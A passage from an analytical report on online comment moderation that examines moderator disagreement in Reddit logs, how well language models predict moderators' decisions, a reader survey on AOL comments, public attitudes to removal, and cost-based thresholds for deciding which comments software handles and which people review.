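In 11,587 pairs of opposite actions on the same comment, the moderator who reversed the decision had served on average 51 days longer than the one who made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65). Alipour and colleagues see a "hierarchy of competence" in which experts correct less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small difference among volunteers, some of whom have moderated since 2012. Seniority also brings authority, so newer moderators may hesitate to overrule senior ones, regardless of who is right. The researchers acknowledge that disputes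 can be exercises of power. They found joining dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators.

### Disagreements that leave no trace

The 0.6% is a poor estimate of how often moderators would disagree, because usually only one of them decides. To measure disagreement, researchers have to show the same comments to several moderators. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two such studies, each with comments from one large discussion subreddit. Two moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments in one study and on 23% of 222 in the other. Moderators' answers differed more often from what had happened to the comments on Reddit, with a mismatch of between 26% and 28%.

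These rates depend on which comments the researchers selected. A sample full of friendly comments would produce less disagreement. The samples were also small, but the gap between 0.6% and 13% is so large that the log must miss most potential disagreements.

Even a detailed rule leaves some cases borderline. r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, forbids rudeness or hostility towards other users. The instructions that Koshy and colleagues wrote to explain this rule allow insults to public figures, so the joke about the mayor would be fine. They also allow criticism of an argument but not of the person making it, though calling an argument "moronic" probably goes too far. Excessive passive aggression counts as hostility. In one of their practice examples, a commenter called another user's statements misogynistic. The forum's moderators had left the comment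 up because it attacked the statements and not the user, but Koshy and colleagues describe the case as borderline.

Moderators settle some disagreements before anyone acts. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 58% said they consulted other moderators while reviewing reports, and 38% said they did not. Some skipped comments they were unsure about and left them for someone else. The New York Times moderators who posted difficult comments in Slack would also leave few conflicts in a log, even if they argued a lot.

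Some conflicts that appear in a log are accidents. In the survey, 74.5% of respondents had experienced a collision, in which two moderators work on the same report at once, though most said it was rare. Occasionally one removes a post while the other tries to approve it. Teams then sort out the result in a private chat. One moderator said he sometimes changed his approach after hearing a colleague's view there. Someone who saw only the log could not tell whether one moderator had deliberately overruled another or the two had happened to act at nearly the same time.

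### How far the text predicts the decision

If software is to settle disputed comments, it matters how much of the answer is in the words. Alipour and colleagues measured this with pointwise V-information (PVI), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). It compares the probability a model gives to the actual decision after reading the comment with the probability it would give without reading it:

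$$\text{PVI} = \log_2 p(\text{decision} \mid \text{comment}) - \log_2 p(\text{decision})$$

Suppose moderators remove half of the comments in a sample. The best estimate of a comment's chance of removal, without its text, is 0.5. For a comment that the moderators did remove, the PVI is about 0.68 if the model raises the estimate to 0.8 when given the text. If the estimate stays at 0.5, the PVI is zero. If it falls to 0.1, the PVI is about −2.3, because the text moved the model's estimate away from the moderators' decision. A higher PVI therefore means the comment is easier for that model.

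The researchers used 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half were disputed, and moderators had removed half of the disputed cases and half of the undisputed ones, and approved the rest. The researchers trained a text classifier, RoBERTa-large, on four-fifths of the cases and had it predict the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had a prediction for every case. Moderators removed one disputed comment that was a string of slurs whose author asked to be banned. It scored 0.91, meaning the classifier put the probability of removal at about 94%. Another began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and came from someone buying investments during a quiet spell at work. Moderators removed it too, for a reason that isn't apparent from the text, and it scored −2.41, meaning the classifier put the probability of removal at about 9%.

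Comments disputed only among people were harder to predict than undisputed comments that only people had handled. Comments in disputes involving a bot were easier to predict than either group. This fits the distinction between disagreement and correction, since anyone who reads the "europoor" comment can see what the decision should be. Undisputed comments handled by a bot were hard to predict, possibly because many bot decisions follow arbitrary local rules or word lists.

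Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that PVI measures how difficult an example is for a particular model. Encrypted text, for example, contains the same information as the original but in a form the model cannot use. They also found that some examples with very low PVI scores had been mislabelled. PVI therefore cannot establish Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that disputed comments are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. A stronger model that could see the whole thread might find many of these comments easier. But if two competent moderators would decide differently, no model can reliably predict which of them will act last.

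### Six language models on the same comments

The researchers then asked six language models whether to approve or remove each comment in the sample. The models received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, but not the thread.

The results use macro-F1, the plain average of a model's F1 scores for removals and approvals. Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments, and a model recommends removing 40, of which 30 are among those 50. Its precision for removals is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.67. The same calculation for approvals gives 0.73, so macro-F1 is 0.70. Because both scores count equally, a model cannot do well by getting only one kind of decision right. When approvals and removals are equally common, guessing at random scores about 0.5 and approving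 everything scores 0.33.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

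Even the best models did about as well as guessing on comments that people disputed among themselves. Scores on undisputed comments were also poor, and a model that scores 0.61 on those is not ready to moderate a forum. Part of the gap between columns may come from the sampling. The researchers balanced approvals and removals across all disputed cases together, not separately for those with and without a bot, and an uneven mix can lower macro-F1.

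Missing context probably explains much of the models' weakness. Over 84% of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey at least sometimes left the queue to find more context. One said that when a borderline comment might be sarcasm or a joke, he checked whether its author had a history of trolling, including in other subreddits. Another refused to consider what people did elsewhere. The models had neither the thread nor the commenter's history, so they had to judge possible sarcasm from the wording alone. All six models were also small or medium-sized, and other tests have given language models different material and instructions.

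For a typical disputed comment, Llama 70B had a roughly 53% chance of agreeing with a given moderator's action. An increase of two standard deviations in PVI raised this to about 65%, while the same increase in the moderator's experience raised it only to about 56%. Typical differences between subreddits moved the chance of agreement between 46% and 60%.

The test also treats the last action in the log as the correct answer. That is reasonable for "europoor", where a person corrected an obvious mistake. But when one moderator approved a comment and another later removed it, the test marks a model wrong for agreeing with the first moderator, even if the rules support both decisions. A low score on these comments partly measures how unpredictable the moderators are.

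These percentages may not apply to news publishers' comment sections. The moderators in the study were volunteers, whereas paid moderators answer to an employer who may be liable for what appears. The communities, which included r/conspiracy and r/socialism, were mostly political or controversial and had chosen to publish their logs. The researchers also discarded everything after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid changes in moderation caused by language models. The bots were therefore mostly keyword filters, and a current language model would be unlikely to mistake "entrenched" for a transgender topic.

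### Sending divisive comments to several people

Alipour and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous comments to several moderators or to more experienced ones. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to send such comments to several moderators on Reddit. It learns from past decisions how each member of a team tends to judge comments, and recommends a vote when it predicts they will disagree. Moderators cannot see others' votes until they have cast their own, so a newcomer cannot simply follow a senior colleague.

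In a simulation on a large public set of toxicity ratings, Venire was almost as consistent as having a panel vote on every comment, while sending only a third of the comments to a panel. On a smaller set, where paid online workers applied the r/ChangeMyView rule against rudeness, it had to send 60%, which would be a lot of extra work for a volunteer team. Neither set of ratings came from moderators judging comments in their own community. Venire predicted which comments would divide the online workers about as accurately as one of those workers could. Software may therefore be able to recognise some divisive comments even if it cannot settle them. For the "europoor" comment, one person reading it would have been enough, without a panel.

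## The same comments judged by readers, software and moderators

Moderation logs record the decisions of moderators and bots, but not whether readers would have decided the same way. Barnoy compared readers, software and moderators on ten real comments from AOL's comment sections. OpenWeb, which runs these sections, supplied records of what its software did when each comment arrived and what a paid moderator finally decided. It also emailed a survey to registered users, and 863 of them judged the same comments, skipping very few, for a total of 8,588 judgements.

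### Ten comments

The ten comments included two from each of five categories: violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. OpenWeb chose them as typical examples after consulting the research team. Users saw the text of the comments in random order and chose whether to leave each one on the website or remove it. They did not know a comment's category or what the software and the moderator had done with it.

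The software had either published each comment pending a moderator's check or held it for approval. The table starts with the comments that users were most willing to keep. Barnoy reports most of these results individually, and the rest can be worked out from the totals.

| Comment | Software | Moderator | Users who would keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doxxing A | Published | Approved | 90.9% |
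| Personal attack A | Published | Approved | 83.0% |
| Violence A | Published | Approved | 82.4% |
| Doxxing B | Published | Blocked | 77.7% |
| Sexually explicit A | Published | Blocked | 66.6% |
| Hate speech A | Published | Blocked | 58.0% |
| Personal attack B | Held | Blocked | 56.4% |
| Violence B | Held | Blocked | 50.5% |
| Hate speech B | Held | Approved | 50.3% |
| Sexually explicit B | Published | Approved | 45.4% |

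Users chose to keep a comment in 66% of their judgements. The software published seven of the ten comments immediately, and moderators approved five. But users were stricter about one sexually explicit comment. It was the only one that most of them wanted to remove, although the software had published it and a moderator had approved it.

The categories explain little of the variation in what users tolerated. The two violent comments were 32 percentage points apart, more than the gap between doxxing, which users tolerated most, and hate speech, which they tolerated least. With only two comments in each category, different examples could easily have changed the order of the categories.

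The software and the moderators disagreed on four comments, including both examples of hate speech. The software published one, which a moderator later blocked, and held the other, which a moderator approved. If the software had relied on a single score, no threshold could have got both right. OpenWeb's system combines several signals, including scores from Perspective API, so the explanation may be more complicated.

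### Agreement corrected for chance

Users' judgements matched the software's decisions 64.67% of the time and the moderators' decisions 54.31% of the time. These percentages need a correction, since two people who both publish most comments will often agree even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side publishes. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

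Users kept 66.12% of comments and the software published 69.98%. (The second figure is not exactly 70% because users skipped some comments.) If these decisions were unrelated, both sides would publish in 0.6612 × 0.6998, or 46.3%, of cases. Both would block or hold in 0.3388 × 0.3002, or 10.2%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of about 56.4%, and kappa is (0.6467 − 0.5644) / (1 − 0.5644), or 0.189. The same calculation for moderators gives 0.086:

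| | Users and software | Users and moderators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both publish | 4,327 | 3,027 |
| Both block or hold | 1,227 | 1,637 |
| Disagree | 3,034 | 3,924 |
| Observed agreement | 64.67% | 54.31% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 56.44% | 50.02% |
| Kappa | 0.189 | 0.086 |

The software's raw agreement with users was 10.4 percentage points higher than the moderators'. About 6.4 of those points arise because the software and the users published at similar rates. A program that published everything would have matched users 66.12% of the time, slightly more often than OpenWeb's software did, but its kappa would have been zero.

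Both kappas are low partly because users disagreed with each other. The software and the moderators each made one decision per comment, so when users split evenly, either decision could match only half of their votes. Given how users voted, the highest kappa that any set of ten decisions could have produced was about 0.28, which a site would have reached by publishing the first five comments in the table and blocking the other five. The software's kappa was reasonably close to this maximum. The moderators also approved five comments, but two of them were among those that users were least willing to keep.

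### How much four comments can show

Barnoy concludes that users' decisions were systematically closer to the software's than to the moderators'. That is true of these ten comments, but the difference comes entirely from four of them, because the software and the moderators made the same decision on the other six.

The comment Doxxing B accounts for just over half of the difference. The software published it, as 77.7% of users would have done, and a moderator blocked it. Without this comment, the software's lead would shrink from 10.4 points to 5.4. The moderator may have had good reason. For example, a street address in a comment looks harmless to a reader who does not know whose it is. Moderators also answer to a publisher that may face legal claims, which could make them stricter.

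On average, a user's agreement with the software was 10.3 points higher than with the moderators, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.2 to 11.4. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the software, 118 agreed more often with the moderators, and 222 agreed equally with both. The interval is narrow because so many users took part, but the result is less certain than it looks because the study used only ten comments. Similar users would probably give similar results on the same comments, but the interval is very little help in predicting what would happen with ten different ones.

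Users also had less information than a moderator normally has. They did not see the article's headline, the rest of the thread or the commenter's name. The joke about the mayor and the calculator would be puzzling without the article about buses. Moderators on the live site could presumably see the thread, so some of the disagreement may come from what each group could see. Only one moderator's decision counted for each comment, and another moderator might have decided differently.

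OpenWeb's involvement is a less serious problem than it first appears. The company designed and ran the survey with some input from Barnoy, who analysed the data independently, and it paid modest research expenses. OpenWeb would benefit from a result that favours its software, but it also trains the moderators who did worse. The choice of participants is more worrying, because they were unpaid volunteers from among OpenWeb's registered users, and people driven away by abusive comments were probably less likely to answer. The survey also described keeping a comment as leaving it "as it is" on the website, which may have nudged people towards keeping it.

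The comparison also treats a hold by the software as equivalent to a user's choice of "remove", which was a final verdict. All ten comments went to a moderator, and the software decided only whether readers could see them in the meantime. Publishing a doubtful comment does little harm if a moderator checks it within minutes, so the software's seven publications do not show that it applied a lenient standard.

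The study could not include comments that the software filtered out before anyone reviewed them, or comments that never reached a moderator, so it offers little evidence about how readers would judge software that acts alone. Users agreed with the software more often, but Barnoy warns against concluding that it is therefore more accurate or legitimate. There is stronger evidence that these users were divided about several uncivil comments, and that moderators blocked some that most of these users would have kept.

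### "Toxic but not enough to justify removal"

The survey also asked users to explain each decision, mostly by choosing from a list of reasons. In 38.2% of decisions to keep a comment, they said it was not toxic. In another 34.8%, they gave a reason along the lines of "toxic but not enough to justify removal". They cited free speech in only 7.8%. A few users said that the comment was just an opinion, that they lacked context or that people could downvote or ignore it.

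Some users thought a comment toxic but kept it because they judged the fault too small to justify removal. Together with the decisions to remove a comment, these decisions show that users objected to the comment in at least 57% of their judgements, although they wanted it removed in only 34%. Moderators blocked half of the comments. Users and moderators may therefore have disagreed less about what was offensive than about how offensive a comment had to be to justify removal. Having users choose their reasons from a list may have exaggerated this pattern, since some might not have thought of the "not enough" answer themselves.

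When users wanted to remove a comment, they chose one of the study's five categories of violation 84.4% of the time, but only 60.7% of those choices matched the category the researchers had assigned. Two people can therefore agree that a comment should be removed but disagree about which rule it breaks. Another 6.4% of the reasons for removal concerned truth, such as "misleading", although the researchers had chosen these comments for their incivility.

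Barnoy found little connection between users' characteristics and whose decisions they agreed with. Older users agreed slightly less with the software, but age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site together explained at most about 3% of the variation. People who posted comments themselves were no more permissive than others, choosing to keep 64% of comments, compared with 68% among registered users with no recorded activity. The survey data did not include political views, which other research has found to matter.

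### What people want removed

Larger surveys also find that many people object to a post without wanting it removed. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented social media posts each in early 2019. The posts ranged from mild generalisations to calls for killing, and targeted women, Muslim immigrants or political camps. Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts they saw, and Germans on 37%. One post said that women should be punched in the face. About 60% of participants considered it very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted it deleted.

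Participants were 55 percentage points more likely to want the platform to act against extreme calls for violence than against moderate discrimination, and 34 points more likely to want action against extreme insults, such as calling a group "stupid animals". They left most of the moderately discriminatory posts, a category that included a demand to ban Muslims from entering the country, unpunished. A site that followed their preferences would therefore act against crude abuse more readily than against some calmly worded intolerance.

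The identities of the sender and the target made almost no difference to these judgements. Context could still matter in moderation, because Munzert and colleagues left out satire and memes and kept the conversations short. They also found that people rated posts after the first as less hateful but were more inclined to delete them. This is further evidence that finding a post hateful and wanting it removed are separate judgements.

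When a post is clearly hateful, most people want it removed. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) asked 13,475 people in ten countries about a post saying that a group of "filthy animals" should be punished. They found that 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, and only 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension was lowest in the United States, at 56.1%, and highest in France, at 82.1%. By that standard, the users of AOL's American site do not look unusually tolerant. They chose removal in 46% of their judgements of the two hate-speech comments, which had divided the software and the moderators.

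Three of the same researchers had earlier co-written *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024), which reported limited demand for moderation and so seems to conflict with this result. De Kleer summarised it as a finding about Americans in *Americans Show Little Support for Content Moderation of Toxic Speech*. Differences in country and in the severity of the posts could both help explain the contrast. A survey that asks whether people want "toxic speech" removed, without showing them examples, would therefore give a publisher little guidance.

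Theocharis and colleagues found that, in all ten countries, people who put protection from harm above free speech were more likely to support removal or suspension. In most countries, people on the right were less likely to support it than people on the left, but ideology made little difference in Slovakia or South Africa. A newspaper with politically mixed readers can expect some of them to object whichever threshold it chooses.

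People also distinguish between intolerance and rudeness, at least in Germany. In Kümpel and Unkel's *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments* (2023), 964 German internet users judged comments that the researchers had altered. Adding an offensive stereotype or a violent threat made people more inclined to delete a comment, but adding profanity or an attack on someone's argument did not. Their distinction roughly matches Rossini's, although the experiment did not test insults aimed at another person.

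Austrians appear less tolerant of such insults. In *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, Wiesner (2026) asked a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users to evaluate ways of moderating insults and misinformation that did not break the law. According to Barr's summary for the University of Vienna, each scenario specified whether the moderator was a person or AI and whether the moderator gave an explanation. The moderator could delete the comment, add a warning label, post a reminder of the guidelines or reply to challenge the comment (counterspeech). Participants generally favoured deletion for insults and more interactive responses, such as counterspeech, for misinformation.

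The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why the Austrian participants preferred deleting insults while most users in the AOL survey kept both personal attacks. The Austrian participants judged how acceptable a moderator's response was, and people may accept a deletion they would not have asked for. The AOL users had to decide for themselves whether to remove a comment, and they had no milder option. Some who considered a comment toxic "but not enough" might have chosen a warning or a reply if the survey had offered one.

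### Whom people trust to decide

Wiesner also found that people accepted moderation by humans more readily than moderation by AI. This is consistent with the AOL results, because OpenWeb's users did not know what the software had decided. Someone may agree with many of a program's decisions and still prefer a person to make them.

The preference for humans may depend on how clear the case is. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment at Cornell University by Marie Ozanne and colleagues. Nearly 400 people believed they were testing a new social network for sharing pictures of food. The other users were bots, and one of them posted a comment that harassed another, either clearly or ambiguously. The site indicated that the comment had been moderated by other users, by AI or by nobody in particular.

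The source of the moderation made little difference to people's trust when the harassment was clear, but when it was ambiguous, they questioned AI more than they questioned other users or an unnamed source. They questioned both the decision and the system's accountability, meaning whether it acted in the interests of all users. Readers might therefore accept software that removes a death threat but object if it removes the joke about the mayor. The moderators interviewed in Vienna similarly welcomed help with clear cases but wanted to decide grey-area comments themselves. However, the human moderators in the Cornell experiment were supposedly fellow users, so the results may not apply to a newspaper's paid staff.

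Other experiments have not found a general distrust of AI. In Molina and Sundar's *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people saw decisions, attributed to AI, a human or both, about posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On the whole, they trusted AI as much as humans. According to Penn State's summary of the experiment, trust was higher when people thought of machines as accurate and objective, and lower when they thought of machines as unable to judge nuance. An ambiguous comment may well make people think of that inability, which would fit the Cornell result.

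*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, who were shown the removal of posts containing profanity or hate speech. They rated removal by an algorithm as more transparent than removal by a human moderator, especially when no explanation was given. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people imagine that an algorithm follows a fixed rule, whereas a person who gives no reason could have had any motive. The experiment measured only perceived transparency, which may differ from how transparent the process is.

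These experiments measured different things, including trust, transparency and acceptance, so their results do not give a single ranking of humans and AI. The experiments by Molina and Sundar and by Gonçalves and colleagues predate ChatGPT, so their participants may have imagined something closer to a word filter than to a program that can discuss the comment with them.

What a site tells people may matter as much as who makes the decision. Gonçalves and colleagues found that sending people to the community guidelines for an explanation made the outcome seem less fair and reduced trust, although the participants were bystanders whose own comments had not been removed. Some of the moderators Shigeoka interviewed also sent commenters links to the rules. Inviting a response may work better. In Molina and Sundar's experiment, people trusted the system more when they could give the algorithm feedback,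 because they felt they had some influence over it.

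## The arithmetic of dividing comments between software and people

The preference for human judgement in ambiguous cases supports a common design in which software handles the comments it can classify with high confidence and people handle the rest. How well this works depends on how many comments break the rules, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how closely the software's confidence matches its accuracy.

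### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 500 break its rules. Its classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted comments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the rules | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Permitted | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one permitted comment in 20. Permitted comments outnumber violations by 19 to 1, so flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the violations.

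The base rate is the share of comments that break the rules, here 5%. In a thread with a base rate of 20%, the same classifier would produce 1,600 correct flags and 400 wrong ones per 10,000 comments. At 1%, it would produce 80 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. A publisher therefore needs to know its own base rate to work out how often a flag will be right.

If the site removed every flagged comment, it would wrongly remove 475 comments a day. If moderators reviewed the flagged comments instead, they could prevent all of these errors by reading fewer than 9% of all comments. The 100 violations the software misses would stay up either way.

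### When to publish, remove or review

Reviewing every flag wastes moderators' time on comments that are almost certainly violations. A better rule uses the probability $p$ that a comment is a violation and three weights for how undesirable each outcome is: $M$ for a missed violation, $W$ for a wrongful removal and $r$ for a review. If $r$ is 1 and $M$ is 10, the site considers preventing one missed violation worth ten reviews.

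Publishing a comment without review has an expected cost of $pM$, because it does harm only if the comment is a violation. Removing it without review has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$. Review costs $r$, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Publishing is cheaper than review when $pM < r$, and removal is cheaper when $(1-p)W < r$. Rearranging these gives two thresholds:

$$\text{publish if } p < \frac{r}{M}, \qquad \text{remove if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{W}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

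This is a form of Chow's rule, or the reject option. "Reject" means that the classifier declines to decide, not that the site rejects the comment. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace the idea to papers Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states more generally that a model should hand over a case when the expected loss from its own prediction is at least the loss from handing it over. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the thresholds are symmetrical. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), handing over a case is treated as 0.2 times as bad as a mistake, so the model decides only when the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

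Suppose $M$ is 10, $W$ is 5 and $r$ is 1. The site publishes comments with a probability below 0.1, removes those above 0.8 and reviews the rest. For a comment with a probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 5 for publishing, 2.5 for removal and 1 for review, so review is the best choice.

If staff become scarcer and $r$ rises to 2, the thresholds move to 0.2 and 0.6. The site now removes without review a comment that has a 0.7 probability of breaking the rules, despite the 30% chance that the rules allow it.

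The effect on the number of mistakes depends on how many comments fall in each range. Suppose the software sorts the day's 10,000 comments into five groups:

| Probability of a violation | Comments | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 |

Applying the rule to these groups gives the following results:

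| | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ | No reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published without review | 9,000 | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Reviewed | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Removed without review | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Missed violations | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrongful removals | 10 | 70 | 250 |

Doubling the cost of a review cuts the number of reviews by two-thirds and increases wrongful removals sevenfold. Without reviewers, the site needs only one threshold, $W/(M+W)$, or one-third. The same is true if a review costs more than about 3.3, because no comment is then worth reviewing.

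The value of $r$ should account for the other work a moderator could do in the time a review takes. If this site's moderators have time for only 300 reviews a day, the site should use the thresholds for a higher $r$, even if their pay hasn't changed.

Reviewers' time is especially scarce on large platforms. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for 2023, when it had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. They criticise fixed thresholds because the numbers of doubtful posts and available reviewers keep changing. On a busy night, a comment may wait for review until nobody is reading the thread. In a quiet hour, moderators may have time to check comments just outside the review range.

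Their alternative is to send a post for review when the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause to other posts. The algorithm estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so in effect $r$ rises as the queue grows. The algorithm did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignored the queue, though a simulation cannot show how real moderators would cope with thresholds that kept changing.

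When there is time to review only some comments, it is better to start with those the model is least certain about than with those it scores as most toxic. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared the two approaches using simulated moderators, and choosing by uncertainty worked better across a range of models and review capacities. Reviewing a comment that is 99% likely to be a violation adds little. With the weights given above to each kind of error, review is most useful at a probability of one-third, where publishing and removal are equally risky.

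### The costs behind a site's settings

Publishers can apply the three-outcome rule without knowing the formula. Barnoy describes a configurable system, presented by Riehle, Wolters and Müller in 2024, that automates decisions according to confidence thresholds and leaves uncertain cases to moderators. Moderators can also overrule the automated decisions. Riehle had earlier worked on a shared system for smaller publishers. In *Building an Integrated Comment Moderation System*, Riehle, Niemann and colleagues argue that only big companies can afford to develop such software, collect the data and train the models themselves.

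Configurable thresholds leave an editorial decision to the publisher, but the trade-offs behind it are easy to overlook. If a site publishes comments below 0.5, removes those above 0.95 and has moderators review the rest, its settings make sense only if missing a violation is twice as bad as having to review a comment, and a wrongful removal is 20 times as bad. Coral's older default sent comments for review from a score of 0.8. If that score were the probability of a violation, the setting would imply that missing a violation is only 1.25 times as bad as having to review a comment. Few publishers would agree with that, so the setting is hard to defend unless the score measures something other than that probability.

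Many publishers would struggle to estimate how much harm either mistake does. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, avoid the problem by limiting the share of each class that the classifier may pass to people. In moderation, a site might send people no more than 30% of violations and 5% of permitted comments. The method then finds the thresholds that best separate the two classes within those limits. It performed well on data on subjects such as credit and hepatitis, but Guan and colleagues did not test it on comments. A publisher would still have to choose the limits, which is easier to discuss when it knows its staffing budget.

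### When scores are not probabilities

Chow's rule works only if the software's scores match real frequencies, a property called calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, 80 out of every 100 comments it scores at 0.8 break the rules. Guan and colleagues point out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that poor estimates make the results much worse.

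Even a perfectly calibrated toxicity score would give the probability that a comment is toxic, not the probability that it breaks the site's rules.

A site can check calibration by asking moderators to judge a random sample of comments with similar scores, without showing them the scores. Suppose they judge 200 comments that scored about 0.8 and find that 120 break the rules, so the real probability is about 0.6. Removing these comments automatically would then produce an average loss of 2 per comment, compared with 1 for reviewing them. The site can correct for this by treating a score of 0.8 as a probability of 0.6, and by sampling and correcting other scores in the same way.

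The correction may not last, because calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier is calibrated when 5% of comments break the rules, and then an election raises the share to 20%. If nothing else about the comments changes, about 35% of those scoring 0.1 will now be violations. Before the election, publishing these comments was almost as good a choice for the site as reviewing them, but now it should review them all.

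### Confident mistakes about sarcasm and coded insults

A classifier can be calibrated overall and still make confident mistakes about a particular kind of comment. In the example above, the software gave 9,000 comments a 1% probability of breaking the rules, and 90 of them did. Suppose 60 of the 9,000 are sarcastic or coded insults, and 45 of those break the rules. The software gives these insults the same 1% score as the harmless comments, although 75% of them break the rules. A calibration check on all 9,000 comments would miss the error because the overall rate is still 1%.

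The site publishes all 60 insults, and no moderator sees them unless a reader complains. If the site lowered the threshold to catch them, it would have to review all 9,000 comments, at a cost of 9,000, to prevent missed violations that cost 900. The site needs information that separates the insults from the harmless comments, such as the article, the rest of the thread or readers' reports. Tests are needed to measure how much current tools gain from such context.

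*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, where examples that look alike to the model belong to different classes, perhaps because it lacks relevant information. The other is novelty, where an example is too different from the training data. A separate filter can detect novelty before the classifier gives a score. Suomi24's system similarly referred unfamiliar messages to moderators.

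Novelty detection might catch an insult that uses a newly invented word. It is less likely to catch the joke about the mayor and the calculator, because the words "triumph" and "genius" are familiar from sincere praise. The model needs to flag comments when it is uncertain about them, and sarcasm can keep a comment from being flagged.

Uncertainty also only partly indicates which comments most need human review. Lykouris and Weng argue that thresholds based on average harm ignore how much the harm varies within a group. One group might consist entirely of mild jibes at the limit of what the site allows, while another is almost all harmless but contains an occasional death threat. Moderators' time may be better spent on the second group, even though it looks safer, because reviewing the jibes prevents little harm whatever the moderator decides. A site that wants people to concentrate on grey-area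 comments should have a reason beyond preventing the most harm, such as fairness to the commenters.

### When reviewers make mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. If reviewers instead make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether or not the comment breaks the rules, the expected cost of a review becomes:

$$r + e\,[\,pM + (1-p)W\,]$$

With $M = 10$, $W = 5$ and $r = 1$, the results are:

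| Reviewer error | Range worth reviewing | Saving from review at $p = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10 to 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0 |

The saving is the difference between the cost of a review and the cost of removing the comment automatically, which is 2.5. An error rate of 10% halves the saving, and at 35% no comment is worth reviewing.

Error rates around 10% are plausible. In the two Reddit studies that Koshy and colleagues cited, pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. If every comment had a right answer, and both moderators made mistakes equally often and independently, each moderator would have been wrong about 7% of the time in the first study and 13% in the second. Their mistakes may not be independent, in which case the true rates could be higher. Reviewers who follow the software's advice are a particular concern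 because they may approve the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

Having more people review a comment reduces errors but costs more. If three independent reviewers each have an error rate of 10%, their majority decision is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But for the comment with a probability of 0.5, the expected cost rises from 1.75 with one reviewer to about 3.2 with three. A vote makes sense only if mistakes cost much more relative to staff time than in this example.

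The formula cannot handle comments that have no right answer. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the software cannot interpret a comment that any moderator would find easy, like the one that began "fellow europoor here", and review is worth paying for in that case. But it may also mean that well-informed moderators would be evenly split. Review then gives the site one moderator's opinion, and errors cannot be counted because there is no correct decision. A moderator could still improve the discussion by asking the commenter a question, but $M$, $W$ and $r$ do not include that benefit.

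Lykouris and Weng's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that a human reviewer can observe a post's true harm, while the software has access to only some of the post's features. That simplification is reasonable for a hidden threat, but it does not fit the Vienna moderators' experience of judging satire.

### Learning when to defer

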